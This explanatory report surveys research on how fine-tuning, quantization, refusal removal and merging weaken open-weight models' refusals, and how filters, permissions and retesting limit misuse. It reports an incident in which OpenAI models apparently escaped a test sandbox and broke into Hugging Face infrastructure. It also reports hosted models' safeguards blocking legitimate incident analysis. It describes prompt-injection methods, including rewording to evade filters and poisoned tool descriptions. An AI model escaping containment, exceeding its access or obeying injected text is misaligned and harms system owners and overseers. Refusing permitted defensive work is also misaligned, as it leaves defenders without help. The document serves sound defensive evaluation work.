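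Companies fine-tune models to teach them a house style or a specialist task. This can weaken a model's refusals even if the training data is harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using five ordinary datasets: three of general or programming instructions with answers, one of school mathematics problems, and one of medical exam questions. Most training runs used only 1,600 examples.

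The researchers then sent each version 288 plainly harmful requests. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. These are the results for four of the models, leaving out a few runs that retrained all the weights:

| Model | Original | Versions with weakened refusals | Other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% (9 versions) | 0.3–1.4% (6) |
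| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46–92% (9) | 22–28% (6) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 12–48% (10) | 0.3–8.3% (5) |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% (9) | 0.3–1.0% (6) |

Fine-tuning on the instruction datasets weakened refusals the most. The mathematics and medical questions usually left refusals intact, but the mathematics problems raised OLMo-2-13B's compliance by 23 to 35 points, so a company can't assume that a technical dataset is safe. Repeating a run with the same data and a different random seed changed compliance by up to 26 points. A company therefore can't assume that a test of one fine-tuned version applies to the next, even if only the seed differs.

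Cao and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They trained a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests using the original model's activations, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it still separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 versions. Just before the answer began, however, the activations for many harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side. Fine-tuning had weakened the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. A test that only asks a model to label requests as harmful or harmless might therefore miss the problem.

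The researchers switched off reasoning in the Qwen3 models, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a model that reasons before it answers. Fine-tuning can also activate a dormant backdoor, which is another reason to test the version the company will deploy.

### Compressed copies

Many people run a quantized copy of a model, which stores each weight with fewer bits. They often check that the copy still writes well and assume it still refuses the same requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this assumption on 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about seven billion parameters.

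In nine of the compressed copies the study tested, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the study's 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods of 4-bit compression. The largest drop was in a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by eight. None of the 22 copies in four milder formats, from Q8_0 down to Q4_K_M, showed this pattern, though one Q4_K_M copy failed the study's wider safety checks.

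Compression can also make a model refuse more. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) found that a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it was not better at recognising danger. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B changed in the other direction: when Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, it continued with harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original.

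Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have these effects. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights gave an average change close to zero, while flipping the sign of every error reversed the direction of the change. The effect therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding, and the number of bits doesn't predict it. This helps explain why earlier studies of quantization disagreed. It also means a buyer can't rely on a result for "the 4-bit version" if someone else made the tested version with different software.

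### Copies with the refusals removed

Some people remove a model's refusals on purpose and publish the result. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) identified 8,608 repositories on Hugging Face by searching for words such as "uncensored". The search terms included "roleplay", so some of these models may never have had their refusals removed. But in a test, 20 representative modified models complied with 80.0% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Smaller modified models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones.

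Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, with little success so far. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had hardened against tampering. For every model, at least one kind of modification greatly increased harmful answers while lowering the score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%.

This is why CAISI treats its prompt-based results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on misuse. Suppose a model complies with 3% of harmful requests under the best known jailbreak, and a modified copy complies with 80%. The 3% is the relevant figure for a company that runs the original model behind its own chatbot. But someone planning a crime can download the modified copy, so the 80% better reflects the help they could get.

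A company might also want a modified copy for legitimate work, such as analysing malware, but removing refusals can affect unrelated behaviour. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original and modified Gemma and Qwen models on financial market decisions. Given identical evidence, the modified models bet on a rise 7 to 12 points more often. The researchers also caught two false findings in their own work, one caused by mismatched quantization and the other by an outdated chat template from a community copy. Anyone comparing an original model with a modified copy should therefore check that the two differ only in the modification.

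People also merge models by combining the weights of two or more. Casper and colleagues list merging among the changes known to impair safety. Test results for the original models don't apply to the merged model, and a buyer may not be able to find out which models were merged, because most methods for tracing a model's ancestry assume it has only one parent. Any modified copy also needs its own file scan.

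### Adding a system prompt and filters

The people who deploy a model can also make it safer. The simplest step is to write protective instructions in the system prompt. Snyk already assumes such instructions in its score, so a company that leaves them out should expect worse results than the score suggests.

Filters are separate programs that check the text going into or out of a model. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *ChannelGuard*, tested the same models with and without one. Their filter compares the meaning of each sentence with 20 known attack phrases and blocks close matches. It checks the user's message and also the text that passes between tools, stored memory and other models. Each figure below is the share of 30 attempts that succeeded:

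| Attack | Model | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Qwen3-4B | 80% | 3% |
| Direct prompt injection | Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 10% |
| Reworded to avoid the known phrases | Qwen3-4B | 63% | 60% |
| Reworded to avoid the known phrases | Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 57% |

A vendor that tested the filter only on known phrases would report a large improvement, but the filter would barely hinder an attacker who can rephrase a sentence.

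The same study shows how a company can lose protection without realising it. In one group of tests, all 90 attacks on GPT-5 running on Microsoft's Azure cloud service failed, but Azure's filter had stopped 54 of them. The researchers call this "borrowed safety". A company that replaces GPT-5 with a downloaded model on its own servers also loses Azure's filter.

Companies often use several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. If two filters let through shares p₁ and p₂ of the same attacks, the share that gets past both is:

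p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two filters that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss 4% if their failures were uncorrelated, but 12% if the correlation, ρ, were 0.5.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an old model with weak refusals. One attack method succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguard. A guard model, a language model trained to classify unsafe text, reduced this to 3%. Another safeguard reduced it to 65%, and the remaining five made no measurable difference. A second attack method, using a thirtieth of the first's search budget, got past the guard model 19% of the time. With all seven safeguards running, the system refused 83% of harmless test requests, many of which resembled harmful ones.

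Filters work best when they check for something specific, such as a password that should never appear in a reply. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks on systems that filtered their output. When the researchers removed the output filter from a system with several other defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak.

Attacks that look like ordinary instructions are harder to filter. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), attackers hid harmful actions in the descriptions of an agent's tools and presented them as routine setup steps. A filter based on Llama Guard reduced the attacks' success rate only modestly for GPT-4o and increased it for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suspect the filter interfered with Gemini's own refusals.

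### Documents, tools and permissions

Many applications use retrieval, finding relevant documents and adding them to the prompt. A filter that checks only the user's message misses this text. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example, based on assumed detection rates, in which an input filter lowers the success rate of injections hidden in documents only from 80% to 76%. Adding an output filter lowers it to 42%, and having a separate model handle the untrusted text lowers it to 4.2%.

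Retrieval also creates a risk that involves no hostile text. An employee might ask for a summary of salary records they have no right to see. Refusal tests and text filters are unlikely to catch this, so the application has to check the employee's access rights before it fetches the records.

A model with tools can do more harm because its output can change things outside the conversation. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) tested protections for coding agents on 132 harmful tool calls. A filter that searched for suspicious text blocked 58 of them (44%). Fixed rules enforced at the operating-system level blocked 124 (94%) and allowed all 120 harmless calls. With five more rules, the system blocked all 132, but the researchers wrote those rules after seeing which attacks got through, so 94% is the better estimate of how it would handle new attacks.

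The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends limits of this kind for agents, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. The Centre advises companies to give an agent only the access it needs, use temporary credentials and monitor its behaviour. It also advises them to decide who owns the system and who can stop it before they connect the system to real data.

### One model in two deployments

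Suppose a company uses the same model for two jobs. One copy summarises reports on a computer with no network connection, and an employee reads each summary. The other is an email agent that can read the company's mail and send messages. Each copy receives 200 documents or emails a year that contain hidden instructions. The model follows those instructions 5% of the time, so each deployment has ten successful injections a year.

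The table uses the earlier formula for expected yearly loss, with invented costs:

| Deployment | What a successful injection does | Harmful results per year | Cost of each | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline summariser | Distorts a summary | 10 | $200 | $2,000 |
| Email agent that can write to anyone | Sends confidential mail to an outsider | 10 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Email agent that can write only to colleagues | Sends a misleading message inside the company | 10 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
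| Email agent whose outgoing mail needs approval | Sends confidential mail if the approver misses it | 1 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The injection rate is 5% in every row, but the expected loss for the unrestricted email agent is 250 times that for the summariser. A model that followed hidden instructions 2.5% of the time would save the company $250,000 a year on the unrestricted agent. Stopping the agent from writing to outsiders would save $480,000 without changing the model.

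The real gap could be larger, because anyone can email the agent, while employees choose what to give the summariser. It could also be smaller, because one distorted sentence in a summary might do more harm than a leaked email if the company relied on that summary to sign a contract. The figure in the approval row is based on the approver catching nine bad messages out of ten, which is optimistic for someone who has already approved 300 harmless ones that morning.

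### When a refusal is the failure

Most tests count a refusal of a dangerous request as a success, but people who defend computer systems often need help with dangerous material. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes such a case. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of the company's infrastructure. It used a malicious dataset to exploit two ways of running code, one of which was a feature for loading datasets that include their own code. F5 Labs reports that the intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking abilities.

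Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and finished the analysis in hours. It says this work would usually take days. Using its own servers also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

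Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but it presented the case cautiously. It said this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. A security team choosing that model should include its own legitimate tasks in the tests and count each refusal as a failure. The same model could then correctly get a good score for incident response and a poor one for a public chatbot.

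### Why capability matters as well as refusal

A model can help with a harmful task only if it complies and is able to do the task:

chance of harmful success = chance of complying × chance of succeeding after complying

Suppose model A complies with 10% of requests to attack a network and succeeds in half of those cases, while model B always complies but succeeds only 4% of the time. As released, they are about equally dangerous, because A carries out a successful attack for 5% of requests and B for 4%. If someone removes A's refusals without reducing its ability, A succeeds on 50% of requests, while B still succeeds on 4%. For open-weight models, capability is therefore often a better guide to serious misuse than the refusal rate.

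Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 both attempted offensive security work when testers asked, so a test of whether they refuse such work would hardly distinguish them. In one July 2026 test, UK AISI / CAISI measured how far each could get in attacking a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' external filters to measure their full ability.

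Kimi K3 completed one of its ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the rate were 10%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it initial access.

The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways, since it had no defenders, a deliberate route to the goal, and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a separate test of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws. But Moonshot AI has since released Kimi K3's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can now train it further or give it better tools. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that a small amount of fine-tuning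 or extra reasoning can raise a model's abilities well above its advertised level, so these results may also understate what people will eventually do with it.

### Unsolved technical problems

Casper and colleagues describe 16 open problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, including how to make safeguards survive further training. Developers often report that their new defences withstand thousands of training steps, but independent testers have usually broken them within several hundred. Even thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

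A more promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. This has worked in some experiments on biological threats, but a model that knew little about the subject could still answer questions when researchers put a relevant textbook or scientific paper in its prompt. A deployer who adds web search or a document library may therefore restore an ability the developer had left out.

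Testers also have no standard way to measure how easily someone can tamper with a model. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025 and found tampering tests reported only for OpenAI's gpt-oss. DeepSeek-R1's documentation mentioned none of the five kinds of safeguard they looked for, although DeepSeek may have used some without reporting them.

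### What to test again after a change

A company that runs its own copy has one advantage over a customer of a hosted service, because the weights stay the same until the company changes them. It can therefore tie most of its testing to its own changes:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, including a repeat of an earlier run | Plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and signs of a backdoor |
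| A quantized copy or a new format | The same prompts on the copy and the original |
| Someone else's modified or merged copy | Everything, starting with a file scan |
| System prompt, chat template or reasoning mode | Jailbreaks, leaks and the company's ordinary tasks |
| A new or updated filter | Reworded attacks and false alarms on real users' requests |
| A new source of documents | Instructions hidden in those documents, and access rights |
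| A new tool or permission | Hijacking attempts on the complete application |

A small test is more informative when both versions of a model are given the same prompts, because only the prompts on which they differ affect the measured change. Of Kaya's 400 jailbreak prompts, 54 got compliance only from the original Llama model and 13 only from the 4-bit copy. The copy's compliance rate was therefore about 10 percentage points lower, or (54 − 13) / 400. If compression had made no overall difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million tests.

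A few changed answers are not cause for alarm. Kaya's 8-bit copies barely differed from the originals, yet the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, in both directions. The company should check whether most changes go one way and have a person read the replies that changed from refusal to compliance.
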